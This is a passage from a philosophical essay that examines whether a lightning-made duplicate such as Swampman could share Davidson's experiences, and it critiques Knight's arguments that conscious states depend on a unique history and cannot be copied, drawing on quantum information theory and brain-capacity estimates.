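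Papineau's reply is simpler, because it leaves nothing to explain. He holds that the brain in space has the same experience as you, but that the experience isn't in itself *of* a triangle. Yours represents a triangle only because such states are correlated with triangles in people like you. Pautz thinks this denies the obvious, since nobody could say what it is like to see an orange roll to the right without using words like "round" and "right". Papineau answers that such words fit experience less neatly than they seem to. If you see a box behind an orange, the part of your experience that corresponds to the box isn't obviously further away from you than the part that corresponds to the orange. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, yet the same coin at arm's length just covers it in both places, and the coin looks the same size each time. These examples count against the idea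 that experiences themselves have sizes and positions. But Pautz claims only that experiences *represent* sizes and positions, so the examples make his claim less obvious without refuting it.

An internalist could also try to build on the colour experiments. The brain's states resemble one another in a pattern, and perhaps a state is an experience of a triangle because of its place in that pattern. But a pattern of resemblances may fit more than one set of shapes. If we replaced every shape with its mirror image, the resemblances among them would stay the same, so the pattern couldn't determine whether the brain was experiencing a left hand or a right one.

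Papineau's response has the awkward result that if the experience of the brain in space isn't of anything, the brain has nothing to be wrong about. Most people would say that it is under an illusion, because it seems to see a triangle and there isn't one. Papineau shares the intuition that a brain in a vat is mistaken, and he thinks that naturalistic theories of representation can accommodate that intuition. But those theories rely on connections between a brain and its surroundings, and a brain in empty space has hardly any.

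### Does an experience fit into an instant?

Horgan and Tienson call experience "temporally thick". People hear a tune as a tune and see an apple moving toward someone's mouth. Even an apple on a table looks as if it is staying still. If experiences take time, a present state that lasts only an instant is not enough for one, and at least a little of the past seems to be necessary.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because an experience *of* a stretch of time may not have to last that long. On *retentional* theories, a momentary state can represent a short stretch of time. The name comes from Edmund Husserl's word "retention", which he used for our awareness of what has just passed. When the third note of a tune sounds, the listener's state represents that note as present and the first two as just past, much as one sheet of a score shows several bars at once. If this is right and internalism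 is true, a duplicate that appeared during the third note could seem to itself to have heard two notes that ended before it existed. The duplicate might still have to exist for a few thousandths of a second to have this experience, since nerve cells take about that long to fire.

On *extensional* theories, which the British philosopher Barry Dainton has defended, experience itself extends over time. Hearing three notes takes as long as the notes do, and the first note is heard in an earlier part of the experience than the third. The listener hears a tune because she experiences neighbouring parts together. No single instant contains an experience of a tune, so a duplicate that existed only for an instant couldn't hear one, however good its brain was.

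A 1972 experiment by Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick shows how closely neighbouring moments depend on one another. They gave people a rapid series of taps on the arm, first several near the wrist and then several nearer the elbow. People felt the taps move up the arm in regular steps, like a small rabbit hopping, and felt some of them where nothing had touched. When all the taps came at the wrist, people felt them there. So where someone feels the second tap depends on where later taps land. Psychologists use the term *postdiction* when a later stimulus changes how a person experiences an earlier one.

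A retentional theorist can say that, once the later taps have arrived, a momentary state represents the whole series, with the second tap farther up the arm than it was. An extensional theorist can say that experience runs slightly behind events, so the brain registers the later taps before the person feels the second one. People may also feel the second tap at the wrist and then immediately misremember it, and their reports alone can't rule this out. The experiment doesn't decide between the theories, but it makes it doubtful that we could divide experience into instants and match each one with what was touching the skin at the time.

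Suppose the extensional theory is right, and hearing a few notes or seeing a bird take off requires two seconds of continuous experience. Swampman can have this if he lasts for five seconds. A heron takes off in front of him, and he sees it go. Every part of that experience, and of the brain activity behind it, is his own. During the next two seconds he seems to remember the stove, although he never stood in the kitchen the memory seems to come from. This experience also lasts as long as the theory requires, and the theory doesn't require the remembered event to have happened.

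Swampman's experience may differ from Davidson's at the very beginning, because Davidson's would have continued from what he was hearing and seeing just before. After that, there is no reason on the extensional theory to expect a difference. Every stream of consciousness begins somewhere, which counts against the objection that each part must continue an earlier part and so no stream could begin with Swampman. A patient waking from a general anaesthetic may have had no experience just before for the new one to continue, yet she can soon follow a tune on the radio.

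## Knight: a conscious state fixes its own past

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James claimed that no state of mind ever recurs exactly. He argued that everything that happens to a person changes her brain a little, and that she could have exactly the same sensation twice only if her brain had stayed the same in between. The French philosopher Henri Bergson made a similar claim in *Creative Evolution* (1907). He thought that the past survives in a person's present and keeps accumulating, so even if the same circumstances return, the person facing them has a longer past.

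James and Bergson were writing about repetition within one life, so their claims don't rule out Swampman. James's reason even suggests that a second brain in the same condition would have the same sensation. A state that never returns could still have more than one possible past. An odometer never shows the same mileage twice unless someone tampers with it, but many different routes could produce a reading of 40,000.

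Knight cites neither of them and claims much more. He thinks a conscious state is like the bills on the spike, because only one stream of consciousness could have led to it from the person's earlier state. Nobody can therefore make it from scratch. He argues for this first with a story about a lottery and then with quantum physics.

### A win made to order

A man has bought a lottery ticket with the numbers 31-41-59-26-53-58 and sits down to watch the draw on television. Call his conscious state at this point C1. If he is very lucky, he will see his six numbers come up one by one and end in C2, the state of having won. He doesn't want to rely on luck, so he has someone build C2 immediately, before the draw, out of other matter. Knight's argument that this can't work goes roughly like this:

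1. The man in C1 could later reach C2.
2. Someone can build C2 now, from different matter.
3. The person in the newly built C2 has no history. He seems to remember watching the draw, but he hasn't watched anything.
4. The man in front of the television will also reach C2, and by then he will have lived through a particular stream of consciousness.
5. Whoever is in the same conscious state is the same person.
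6. So one person, in one state, both has and hasn't lived through that stream.

Knight concludes that step 2 is false. The only way to get somebody into C2 is to start with him in C1 and wait.

Step 4 is puzzling, because building a second man doesn't affect the lottery draw. Knight's reason is that C2 was supposed to be *this* man's future state, so if he never enters that state, nobody has built it. But a possible future state needn't be an actual one. The argument is easy to repair by supposing that the man happens to win, and the remaining steps then work as before.

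The more serious problem is step 6. Two cups of tea can both be at 60 degrees when one has cooled from boiling and the other has been warmed from cold. Only one has cooled, but that doesn't contradict their being at the same temperature, because having cooled isn't part of being at 60 degrees. Likewise, having lived through the draw may be a fact about how the man reached C2 and not part of C2. *Seeming* to have lived through it is part of C2, but the newly built man has that too. Knight infers that C2 depends on its history, but the contradiction arises only if the history was already part of C2.

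He could reply that the cups of tea are two things, whereas step 5 makes the two men one person, and one person can't both have watched the draw and not have watched it. But the newly built man is in C2 before the draw and the other man is in C2 after it, and one person can have watched a draw at the later time and not at the earlier one. The builders could remove the difference in timing by waiting until the last ball drops. One person would then be sitting in an armchair and standing in a laboratory at the same time. Someone who accepts that would have to say that he is sitting in one body and standing in the other, and could also say that he watched the draw in one body and not in the other.

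Knight also says the plan was hopeless from the start, because C2 depends on random events that haven't happened yet. *Winning* does depend on them, but the builders can make a man who seems to see 31-41-59-26-53-58 on a screen without knowing how the balls will fall, just as a forger can print tomorrow's newspaper with any result he likes.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would prove less than Knight wants. He says it doesn't matter which stream takes the man to C2. So the argument could show at most that C2 needs *some* history, as a banknote needs an issuing bank, not that only one history could lead to it. The man might have seen 20-20-20-20-20-20 come up and then had his memory altered so that he ended in C2 anyway. Knight dismisses objections that rely on rearranging someone's matter as "merely quibbles". But altering memory is the most obvious way to reach the same state by a different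 route, so he needs a reason to exclude it.

### One state, one person

Step 5 assumes that the same conscious state means the same person. Knight thinks physicalism supports this assumption. If two identical physical states produced two different people, he says, something non-physical would have to account for the difference. Knight (2019) explains this in terms of types and tokens in *Refuting Strong AI*. Two new pennies are two tokens of one type, or two things of the same kind. Physically identical conscious beings, he claims, would be the same token as well as the same type, because there would be no physical difference between them.

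But there would be a difference, since they would be in different places and made of different matter. The writer Richard Carrier makes the general point with copies of his own book. They have the same content, but if somebody burns one, the others don't catch fire. Nothing non-physical makes them separate books. Knight answers that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so the same arrangement of matter must produce the same conscious state wherever it is. That is a good reason to expect the same *kind* of state, but it doesn't show that there is only one state.

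Knight's second defence is that he wins either way. If scientists build a perfect replica of him on Mars and it turns out to be someone else, then they haven't copied *him*, and he says he has no interest in debating who the replica might be. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to step into a teleporter, but it changes what the argument is about. If a conscious state includes the identity of the person who has it, only Davidson could ever be in Davidson's conscious state, and we don't need physics to show it. Nearly everyone agrees that Swampman isn't Davidson. The dispute is over whether Swampman could feel, perceive and seem to remember just what Davidson would have.

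Knight's later work allows for more similarity between people's experiences than his earlier slogans suggest. Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, treats a person's identity as part of their conscious state, so no two people can share a state. He adds that two people, Alice and Bob, could have states that felt identical or nearly so, though Alice would have hers as Alice and Bob his as Bob. An internalist who thinks that Swampman feels what Davidson would have felt can accept all of this.

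### The Unique History Theorem

With the quantum argument, Knight tries to show that different histories can't lead to the same state. The argument begins with measurement. Before anyone measures an electron's spin, the electron can be in a combination of "up" and "down". Physicists disagree about what happens during a measurement, and Knight avoids the dispute by requiring only that it leave a lasting correlation between the outcome and something else, such as the position of a pointer.

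Knight supports this with "quantum eraser" experiments. Particles that pass through two slits build up a striped pattern on a screen if nothing records which slit each one went through. If a device records this, the stripes disappear. If the experimenters then erase the record completely, they can recover the stripes by sorting the particles according to the result of the erasure. He concludes that if every trace of a measurement is gone, the measurement never happened.

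Suppose a measurement could come out as A or B, and the two outcomes lead to different physical states. If those states could later develop into exactly the same state, that state would contain no trace of whether the outcome had been A or B, and on Knight's definition there would have been no measurement. So the two states can never develop into the same one, and every physical state carries a record of all the measurements that led to it. Whether physics works this way is open to dispute, but even if it does, Knight still has to extend the conclusion from physical states to conscious ones.

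Knight uses two examples. In one, a woman measures an electron's spin, and a large "A" or "B" flashes on a screen. In the other, a random quantum error in a tax office computer determines whether a man gets a cheque for $1,000 or a letter demanding $1,000. If the cheque comes, he phones his mother, drives to the bank and has a car accident on the way. If the demand comes, he kicks a hole in the wall and finds a million dollars in gold behind it. It is hard to imagine these two lives leading to exactly the same experience. Knight stresses that the man's experience would have to be the same in every respect as it would have been with the other outcome, so forgetting the letter wouldn't be enough.

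The woman's case is harder for Knight because the two flashes differ so little. He deals with it by introducing *lag*, the number of measurement outcomes that have affected a person's physical state but not yet her conscious state. If two random events occur in the laboratory without affecting what the woman experiences, her lag rises to one and then to two. If she then notices a third result, which could not have occurred unless the first two had gone as they did, her experience depends on all three and her lag falls to zero. For her experience to lose its connection with the third result, she would have to enter a state that reflected neither that result nor the next random event. Her lag would jump from zero to two in one step, although only one new event had occurred.

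Knight can't imagine what such a jump would be like. He concedes that he hasn't shown that it's physically impossible, though he suspects it is. He argues that it couldn't matter for long. People notice the flicker in a film that runs well below 20 frames a second, so awareness must keep up with events to within a fraction of a second. He grants that a conscious state might not settle what happened in the last second or two, but he thinks it settles everything before that. This gives him the Unique History Theorem: over any period in which lag is insignificant, only one stream of consciousness leads from an earlier conscious state to a later one.

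The exception for lag is much larger than Knight supposes. The flicker of a film shows how quickly an event enters awareness, but not how long it stays there. By Friday the woman may have forgotten which letter flashed on Tuesday. Her brain and the laboratory may still contain traces of it, but if those traces make no difference to her experience, her physical state reflects an outcome that her conscious state doesn't. This is lag by Knight's definition, and it could last for years. To avoid this conclusion, he would have to say that every result she noticed continues to affect every experience she has afterwards. That is believable for the man who found the gold, but much less so for a single letter on a screen.

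Knight's argument has a further gap, because a conscious state could have several possible pasts even if each physical state has only one. Knight assumes that many physical states could produce the same conscious state, which seems right, since moving one molecule in someone's brain presumably needn't change how she feels. So the conscious state has only one past if all those physical states share the same past in every respect that the person experienced. Similarly, everyone has one pair of biological parents, but we can't identify someone's parents from her height, because people with different parents can be the same height.

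Knight tries to close the gap by appealing to what the woman would experience next. Suppose she could reach the same experience after seeing either letter. Her physical state would still differ in the two cases, and might lead to different experiences a moment later. He infers that her conscious states were already different, each about to lead to a different experience. But a man bored in a waiting room isn't bored in a different way because his phone is about to ring. What happens next can show that his surroundings or his brain were different without showing that he felt different beforehand.

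### Swampman's first moment

Knight claims that nobody can create a conscious state de novo, but in a footnote he exempts a person's first conscious state, which has no history. He says he can explain his own first conscious state no better than anyone can explain the first physical state of the universe. He needs the exemption because otherwise nobody could ever have become conscious.

The theorem's exemption for a person's first conscious state seems to cover Swampman if he is a new person. Knight would presumably answer that the exemption can't apply to a state that is the same as one of Davidson's, because the same state would mean the same person, and Davidson had been conscious for decades. So lightning could create someone conscious, but it couldn't put him in Davidson's conscious state.

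How much this excludes again depends on whether a conscious state includes the identity of the person who has it. If it does, Swampman's first moment could feel exactly as Davidson's would have and still be a different state, because it belonged to someone else. If it doesn't, Knight has no reason to say that Swampman would have to be Davidson, and the exemption applies to Swampman as it does to any newcomer.

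In the footnote, Knight doesn't say how rich a first conscious state can be. He might want to add that it must be simple, since a baby presumably doesn't begin with an apparent memory of burning a hand on a stove. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that it is impossible to give someone a false memory by creating a new conscious state that contains one, but he presents this as a consequence of the theorem, which doesn't apply to first states. He would need another reason to rule out a Swampman who starts with many apparent memories.

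In his discussion of copied brains, Knight imagines a carpenter who watches a backhoe level the ground for a new house. A duplicate of the carpenter's brain would contain the same stored information, but Knight denies that it would give rise to the same experience. The carpenter's experience is correlated with real events, including the movement of several tons of soil. Knight says a person must have that history to have that experience. A duplicate of Knight's own brain would lack his history, and "in the unlikely event" that it was conscious at all, its conscious state wouldn't be his.

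This makes Knight an unusual phenomenal externalist. Dretske thought that experience depends on what a creature's senses evolved to do, while Knight thinks that it depends on physical correlations extending far beyond the body. Swampman's matter has the physical past of a dead tree, so he matched Davidson only inside the skin and was never a complete physical duplicate in Knight's full sense.

The carpenter example shows that two experiences can have different causes, which nobody denies. It is less clear why soil that moved last week should affect how things feel to him now, except through the changes it made in his brain. Knight says that conscious states with different histories could be told apart from the inside, even if no outside observer could tell one brain from the other. But if the brains match, the carpenter and his duplicate will describe their experiences in the same words,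 so nothing the carpenter says could be evidence of the difference he supposedly notices. Knight's claim is again mainly that the duplicate's state wouldn't be *his*, which an internalist can accept.

### Two apples

Knight has another argument against copying that doesn't rely on the Unique History Theorem. In *Refuting Strong AI*, he asks you to imagine that someone takes your brain apart and later assembles two perfect copies of it, very far from each other. While the copies match, he says, they produce a single experience, which is yours. Then one copy bites into a red apple and enjoys it, while the other finds a green one unpleasantly sour.

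Knight considers three possibilities. Your stream of consciousness can't stop, because either copy alone would have continued it, and neither copy can affect the other faster than light. You can't experience both apples, because no signal could connect the two places in time for one experience to depend on both. So you must experience only one. Knight concludes that no conscious being can experience more than one stream from a given conscious state, and he calls this the Single Stream of Consciousness Theorem. He thinks it also follows from the idea that there are countless universes. Many of them would contain exact duplicates of him, some of which must be starting to differ from him right now, yet he experiences only one stream.

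He then applies the theorem to computers. Suppose a program becomes conscious at a certain step and then has some experiences. An engineer resets it to that step and gives it different input. If running the program is all that consciousness requires, the same being now has a second stream of experience from the same conscious state, which the theorem rules out. Knight concludes that consciousness isn't an algorithm and that no computer will ever be conscious. *Killing Science Fiction* adds that software has no essential history, since chimpanzees hitting keys at random could type the same program as a human programmer. That is true of the program's text, but a particular *run* does have a history, because the contents of the computer's memory depend on earlier inputs. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nobody could repeat a conscious run.

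A year later, Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, rejected even the option of experiencing just one stream. Suppose two copies of Alice come into existence so far apart that no light could pass between them before they start to differ. According to special relativity, there is no fact about which copy came first, because observers can disagree about the order without any of them being wrong. So no law of nature could make only the first copy Alice, and no signal from one copy could prevent the other from being Alice too. Making the copies one after the other doesn't help, because what Alice experiences in the earlier copy would then depend on whether anybody later makes another. If a conscious state could be copied, Alice would have to experience both streams, just one or neither. Knight rules out all three and concludes that copying a conscious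 state is impossible.

The weak point is the word "both". No single experience could include the taste of both apples, and relativity gives a good reason for that. But there could be two experiences, one in each place, each a continuation of Alice's earlier life. Neither taster would know what the other was tasting, so nothing would have to travel between them, and nothing would have to select one experience over the other. When Knight asks "Which will Alice experience?", he assumes that her future must follow a single path, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

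Members of an online discussion group made much the same objection within days of seeing the 2019 paper, in a thread begun by Meeker (2019), *Why Consciousness Cannot Be Algorithmic*. Stathis Papaioannou thought that Knight's mistake was being unable to imagine a person expecting to become one or other of his copies. Bruno Marchal saw no difficulty in having two futures, which he said happens to amoebas "all the time". An amoeba that divides doesn't have to continue as only one of its halves. (Someone could reply that nobody has ever wondered what it will be like to be an amoeba next week.)

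The February 2026 preprint *Eleven Identical Brains Reveal a Non-Copyable Component of Conscious Identity* uses a similar set of options for a different purpose. It argues that if several identical brains exist at once, no theory that identifies consciousness with brain structure or information processing can explain where the original consciousness goes. Knight keeps the assumption that consciousness depends wholly on something physical and instead gives up the assumption that it can be copied.

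### Identity or copying

Knight makes the relativity argument more carefully in the 2025 version, where he lists three assumptions that he argues can't all be true: that some physical state is sufficient for a given conscious state, that a person keeps her identity as that physical state develops, and that someone could make another instance of the physical state elsewhere. Since the second and third both presuppose the first, he concludes that people don't keep their identity over time in this sense, or conscious states can't be copied, or both.

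This is a much better argument, and it hardly needs relativity, as Knight comes close to acknowledging. If the woman who tastes the red apple *is* Alice, and the woman who tastes the green one *is* Alice, then each is the other, which is hard to believe when one is enjoying her apple and the other isn't. Philosophers have long known that strict identity doesn't fit cases in which one person becomes two. Derek Parfit, among others, used such cases in 1971 to question whether identity over time is what we think it is. Knight calls these arguments circular, because they assume that brains can be copied and he is trying to show that conscious states can't be. But his own conclusion now leaves both options open, and a follower of Parfit can choose the other one.

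Knight has two main reasons for keeping identity. One is that science depends on it. A scientist who sets up an experiment, runs it and analyses the results must expect to be the same person throughout, or she would have no reason to trust her findings. Yet scientists often hand an experiment over to a colleague halfway through. They need an accurate record of what has been done, and a copy of the scientist could read her notes as well as she could.

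His other reason is that everyone believes in identity. He imagines a travel agent who offers you a week in Tahiti for $10,000. For $6,000, an exact copy of you will go while you lie under anaesthetic at home, and for $2,000 a fairly good copy will go. Knight thinks that anyone would ask, "What will *I* experience?" That seems true, and it shows how much people care about their own future, but it doesn't show that the question always has a single answer. In ordinary life nobody divides in two, so the belief that each person has just one future would serve everybody well even if it didn't hold in every possible case.

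The weaker conclusion also changes Knight's view of machines. In 2019 he held that no computer would ever be conscious, and in 2020 he said that probably none could be. In the 2025 paper he allows that a computer might have a kind of consciousness without lasting identity. He still denies that anyone could upload him, because either the state can't be copied or there is no lasting "him" to transfer.

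None of these arguments about copying applies directly to Swampman. They derive contradictions from two continuations of one person, and lightning left only one, since Davidson died as his replica appeared. Knight could say that lightning might have struck two trees, and that whatever prevents two replicas must already prevent the first. But someone who thinks that identity can't survive duplication might reasonably say that a single replica is Davidson and that neither of two would be. Or they might say that no replica is ever Davidson, in which case having two creates no contradiction.

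Knight suggests that lightning might be unable to recreate Davidson's conscious state because of *quantum no-cloning*, the theorem that no procedure can take an unknown quantum state and produce a second one exactly like it. But the tree's matter fell into the right arrangement by chance, without anyone copying Davidson, and the theorem doesn't rule out two things happening to be in the same state. Without some other obstacle, Knight notes in *Refuting Strong AI*, the universe would apparently need to store a list of every conscious state anyone had ever been in, and make it instantly available everywhere, so that no state could occur again.

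Even such a list wouldn't exclude the Swampman who matters most here. A minute after the strike, he is supposed to be in the state that Davidson *would* have been in if the lightning had missed. Davidson never reached that state, so a ban on copies and repeats would allow Swampman to be in it. Only the claim that the state could have had no other past would exclude him.

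## Can two different pasts lead to the same present state?

If Davidson's conscious state could have come about in only one way, lightning couldn't put Swampman in that state. Knight's argument for this starts from the premise that when a measurement could come out as A or B, the two resulting physical states "could never evolve to the same physical state". This is probably true of the universe as a whole, but it isn't true of every part of the universe, so it need not be true of a brain.

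### Nothing disappears from the whole

Quantum mechanics measures how alike two states are by their *inner product*. This number has size 1 if the states are the same and 0 if some measurement could always tell them apart. An electron's spin-up and spin-down states, for example, have an inner product of 0. As long as nothing outside a system interferes with it, its state changes in a way that physicists call *unitary*, and a unitary change leaves every inner product as it was. If U is the change over some period, and ψ and φ are two possible starting states, then

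⟨Uψ|Uφ⟩ = ⟨ψ|φ⟩

Two states that start with an inner product of 0 therefore still have an inner product of 0 a year later. They can't have become the same state, because that would require an inner product of 1. So Knight is right about closed systems, but he doesn't need to build a lasting difference into his definition of measurement, because unitary change already guarantees one.

The guarantee fails if measurement makes quantum states *collapse*, as some physicists think, because collapse isn't unitary. For example, if one electron's spin points left and another's points right, a vertical measurement of each has an even chance of giving "up". If both come out up and collapse is real, both spins now point up, and neither electron holds any trace of which way its spin used to point. Knight stays neutral about collapse, so he can't assume the guarantee holds.

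Even without collapse, the premise doesn't exclude Swampman. If the universe is a closed system, only one past could have led to its present state. This is also true of a universe containing Swampman, and that universe's past includes a dead tree and a bolt of lightning. To exclude Swampman, Knight needs a rule that Davidson's *conscious state* could have only one past, wherever it occurred.

### What a part can lose

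Imagine a closed system with two parts, a memory and its surroundings. The memory holds either A or B, and the surroundings are blank, which we can write as 0. The two parts then exchange states:

|A⟩|0⟩ → |0⟩|A⟩

|B⟩|0⟩ → |0⟩|B⟩

In each expression the memory comes first and the surroundings second. The exchange moves the letter to the surroundings and leaves the memory blank whichever letter it held, so the memory's present state has two possible pasts. The two versions of the whole system have an inner product of 0 both before and after the exchange, and a second exchange would restore the memory. The law for closed systems holds for the whole system throughout, but it doesn't apply to the memory alone because the memory isn't closed.

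Braunstein and Pati prove a general result of this kind, the *no-hiding theorem*, in *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations*. Suppose a unitary process leaves one part of a system in a state that doesn't depend on that part's original state. Then the rest of the system contains the original state in full, and none of it lies in the correlations between the two parts. Ordinary information can be hidden in correlations. For example, someone can scramble a message with a random key so that neither the scrambled text nor the key reveals anything alone, but a person with both can read the message.

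The theorem supports Knight insofar as the difference always survives somewhere. But it describes what happens when a part has lost all information about its earlier state, so it doesn't support the view that parts can't lose it all. Braunstein and Pati present the theorem as a generalization of Landauer's principle, according to which erasing a bit of information must add at least a bit's worth of entropy to the surroundings.

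The woman in Knight's laboratory has forgotten by Friday which letter flashed on the screen on Tuesday. The flash left traces of the letter in the light that reached her eyes, the walls and the window, and in changed connections between her nerve cells. Over the next three days those connections may weaken or change again, while her body and the walls give off heat. If her brain on Friday is the same in every respect that affects her experience, whichever letter she saw, then one conscious state has two possible pasts. As Knight allows, her brain needn't be the same atom for atom in both cases.

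The rest of the planet may lose the letter as well. The IBM physicist Charles Bennett discusses such losses in the slides for a 2009 talk, *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past*. He shows a photograph of dried mud in Las Vegas in 1965, pitted with small craters from raindrops. More rain washed the craters away a few days later. Without the photograph, the record of where the drops fell would probably have left the Earth as heat radiation. Bennett estimates that each square metre of the Earth's surface radiates about 10³⁰ bits of randomness a year, while the rock below can durably capture only about 10²². The lost record is still in the universe, but nobody could reach it without travelling faster than light.

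Bennett draws a bolder conclusion, that once the last trace has escaped, people on Earth have little justification for thinking that one alternative happened and the others didn't. He concedes that his preference for this view is a matter of taste. The case of the forgotten letter doesn't depend on it. Even if the letter was definitely an A, the woman could have been in the same state on Friday had it been a B.

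*Changing the past by forgetting* (Mitra, 2009) describes a more controlled case, in which a conscious machine backs up its memory every day. It restores the last backup whenever it learns of an approaching disaster, and occasionally for no reason. Suppose that at each step it has a one in a million chance of learning about a disaster and a one in a hundred chance of restoring itself for no reason. By Mitra's formula, a machine that has just restored its memory then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a disaster ahead. It can't tell whether a disaster is ahead, because its state is the same either way.

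Mitra assumes that there is no collapse, and that a finite description, like a list of the settings of a computer's bits, captures everything about the state an observer finds herself in. Any further quantum detail counts as part of the surroundings. Mitra expects news of the disaster to have affected the observer's exact quantum state in many cases, but thinks it unreasonable to assume that it must therefore have affected her consciousness. (The paper's title refers to a much more speculative idea, that an observer might escape a disaster by forgetting about it. By Mitra's own calculation, the overall chance of facing the disaster stays the same.)

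Knight would reject the assumption that a finite description captures a conscious state, so the example doesn't refute him. But it shows that someone can accept that quantum mechanics is always unitary and still hold that two different pasts can lead to the same state of mind.

Mitra also describes an experiment, proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, that poses a problem for Knight's definition of measurement. An observer measures an electron's spin, and a carefully designed process then reverses the measurement so that the observer forgets the result but still remembers having obtained one. If there is no collapse, the electron returns to its original state and no record of the result exists anywhere. On Knight's definition the measurement never happened, yet the observer correctly remembers making it. Nobody can do this with a person, but Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's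 Brain and Wigner's Friend*, remarks that it is possible in practice for "atom-sized friends".

### Making the mind bigger

Knight can still save his premise, because he doesn't claim to know how large the physical state underlying consciousness is. He says it might be a set of connections in the brain, the whole brain, the body, the planet or the universe. If it includes the light that escaped through the laboratory window, the woman's Friday state still depends on which letter she saw, because that light differs in the two cases.

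By Friday, however, the light is almost 80 billion kilometres away, about 17 times as far as Neptune. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) states in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that if Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled particles, nothing Alice does to hers can change the probability of any result Bob gets from his. Likewise, nothing that happens to the light can change the probability that the woman says "I've forgotten which letter it was", or that a scan of her brain gives a particular reading. If her conscious state still depends on the light, nothing she says or does can ever reveal that dependence, just as nothing the carpenter said could distinguish him from his duplicate.

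He also cannot stop at a boundary such as the walls of the laboratory or the top of the atmosphere, because the record can leave any such region, just as it left her brain.

That pushes him towards treating the whole universe as the underlying state, which would then explain very little. The woman, her colleague and a heron in a swamp would all depend on the same physical state. Something more specific would have to explain why one of them is bored and another is hungry, and the obvious candidate is what is happening in each brain. It would also be trivially true that nobody can copy a conscious state, because nobody can make a second universe. Knight set out to find a falsifiable prediction about whether anyone could ever teleport or upload him, but this claim would remain true however well engineers learned to copy brains.

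### Copying and coincidence

The no-cloning theorem seems at first to offer Knight another route, and its proof is short enough to give here. Suppose a machine can copy the states 0 and 1, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must act on each component of a combined state separately and add up the results. If it receives α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, it therefore produces

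α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two true copies of the original would instead be

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These agree only if α or β is zero. So no machine can copy every state that someone might put into it.

The proof doesn't rule out the same state occurring twice. Aaronson notes that anyone who knows how a state was prepared can repeat the preparation. Lightning could match a state only by chance, and because quantum states vary continuously, the chance of an *exact* match is zero. The chance that two people are exactly the same height is also zero, but many people are the same height for all practical purposes. A very close match would be enough for Swampman unless the slightest physical difference always changes a conscious state, and Knight doesn't think it does.

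Many people still suspect that no-cloning has something to do with minds. Gidney (2016) observes in *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain* that the idea tends to come up whenever people discuss whether teleportation would kill the traveller. If a person's identity depends on quantum information, nobody can duplicate her. Quantum teleportation can move an unknown quantum state, but it destroys the original, so no second traveller would be left behind.

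Aaronson's more careful version involves "freebits", quantum states left over from the Big Bang about which nobody could know even the probabilities. If freebits sometimes influence whether a nerve cell fires, no technology could fully predict a person or make a perfect copy of her. Aaronson says in his abstract that he remains "skeptical" of this picture, and he claims only that it is sensible and that experiments could refute it. He also doubts that the brain is a quantum computer, since complicated entangled states would hardly last in such a hot, wet place. He considers the evidence overwhelming that the brain stores information classically, at least on the scale that interests most neuroscientists.

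In an after-dinner talk, *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition* (2016), Aaronson said that whether the theorem prevents us from duplicating someone's subjective identity depends on how accurate the copy must be. Copying her neurons and synapses might be enough, and then the theorem would be no obstacle, but it would be if the copy had to be accurate down to the molecules. He said of the idea that each of us has something uncopyable, "I don't know if that's true or not".

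Knight cites Aaronson but treats the puzzles about duplicates differently. Knight counts their disappearance as an advantage of his theorem. Aaronson would also be glad to see them go, but he won't treat that as evidence, because the universe has "never shown any particular tendency to cater to human philosophical prejudices".

A state can be impossible to copy and still have more than one possible past. Nobody can copy the order of a deck of cards locked in a safe, but many different shuffles could have produced it. Even if Aaronson's suggestion is true and Davidson couldn't be scanned and duplicated, it wouldn't follow that his present state could have arisen in only one way.

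### Red wine after white

Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, approaches the past differently, by counting bits. Suppose you are drinking wine on a beach at sunset, and your next sip is red. You may have been drinking red until then, or you may have been drinking white. The sunset, the sound of the waves and the taste in your mouth are the same in both cases, but you are surprised only if you had been drinking white. So your experience at a moment depends on more than what reaches your senses then.

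This is clearly true, but it leaves open *how* the earlier sip makes a difference. Knight treats the conscious state C at a given time as a function of the present sensory input S and every earlier one:

C(tₙ) = g(S(tₙ), S(tₙ₋₁), …, S(t₀))

He infers that specifying the state takes as many bits as specifying all those inputs. But the earlier inputs might matter only through the condition B in which they left the brain:

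C(tₙ) = h(S(tₙ), B(tₙ₋₁))

Ordinary computer programs work like this, and B doesn't have to grow over time. Someone who expects white wine will be surprised by red, whether the expectation came from an earlier sip or a misread label. If Swampman appeared with a glass of red in his hand and a brain that expected white, he would be surprised too.

The calculation starts with a "stimulus frame", the smallest unit of sensation that a person can consciously tell apart from others. Knight estimates that specifying one takes 25,000 bits for sight, 320 for hearing, 40 each for smell and taste, and 150,000 for touch. The total is 175,400, which he rounds up to 200,000. At 15 frames a second, day and night for 100 years, a person has 47.3 billion frames, or 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits. He estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 connections each and 4.7 bits per connection, which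 gives 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. The requirement is about 3.4 times the capacity, so he concludes that the brain, as we now understand it, can't be a classical digital computer.

Knight calls his estimates conservative, but the gap shrinks quickly under modest corrections. People don't take in 15 distinguishable frames a second while they are asleep, and there is no need to round the sensory total up:

| Assumptions | Bits per frame | Frames in 100 years | Bits needed | Multiple of capacity |
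| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight's figures | 200,000 | 47.3 billion | 9.46 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 |
| Unrounded sensory total | 175,400 | 47.3 billion | 8.30 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 |
| Eight hours' sleep a night left out | 200,000 | 31.6 billion | 6.31 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 |
| Both corrections | 175,400 | 31.6 billion | 5.54 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 |
| Both, with touch cut tenfold | 40,400 | 31.6 billion | 1.27 × 10¹⁵ | 0.5 |

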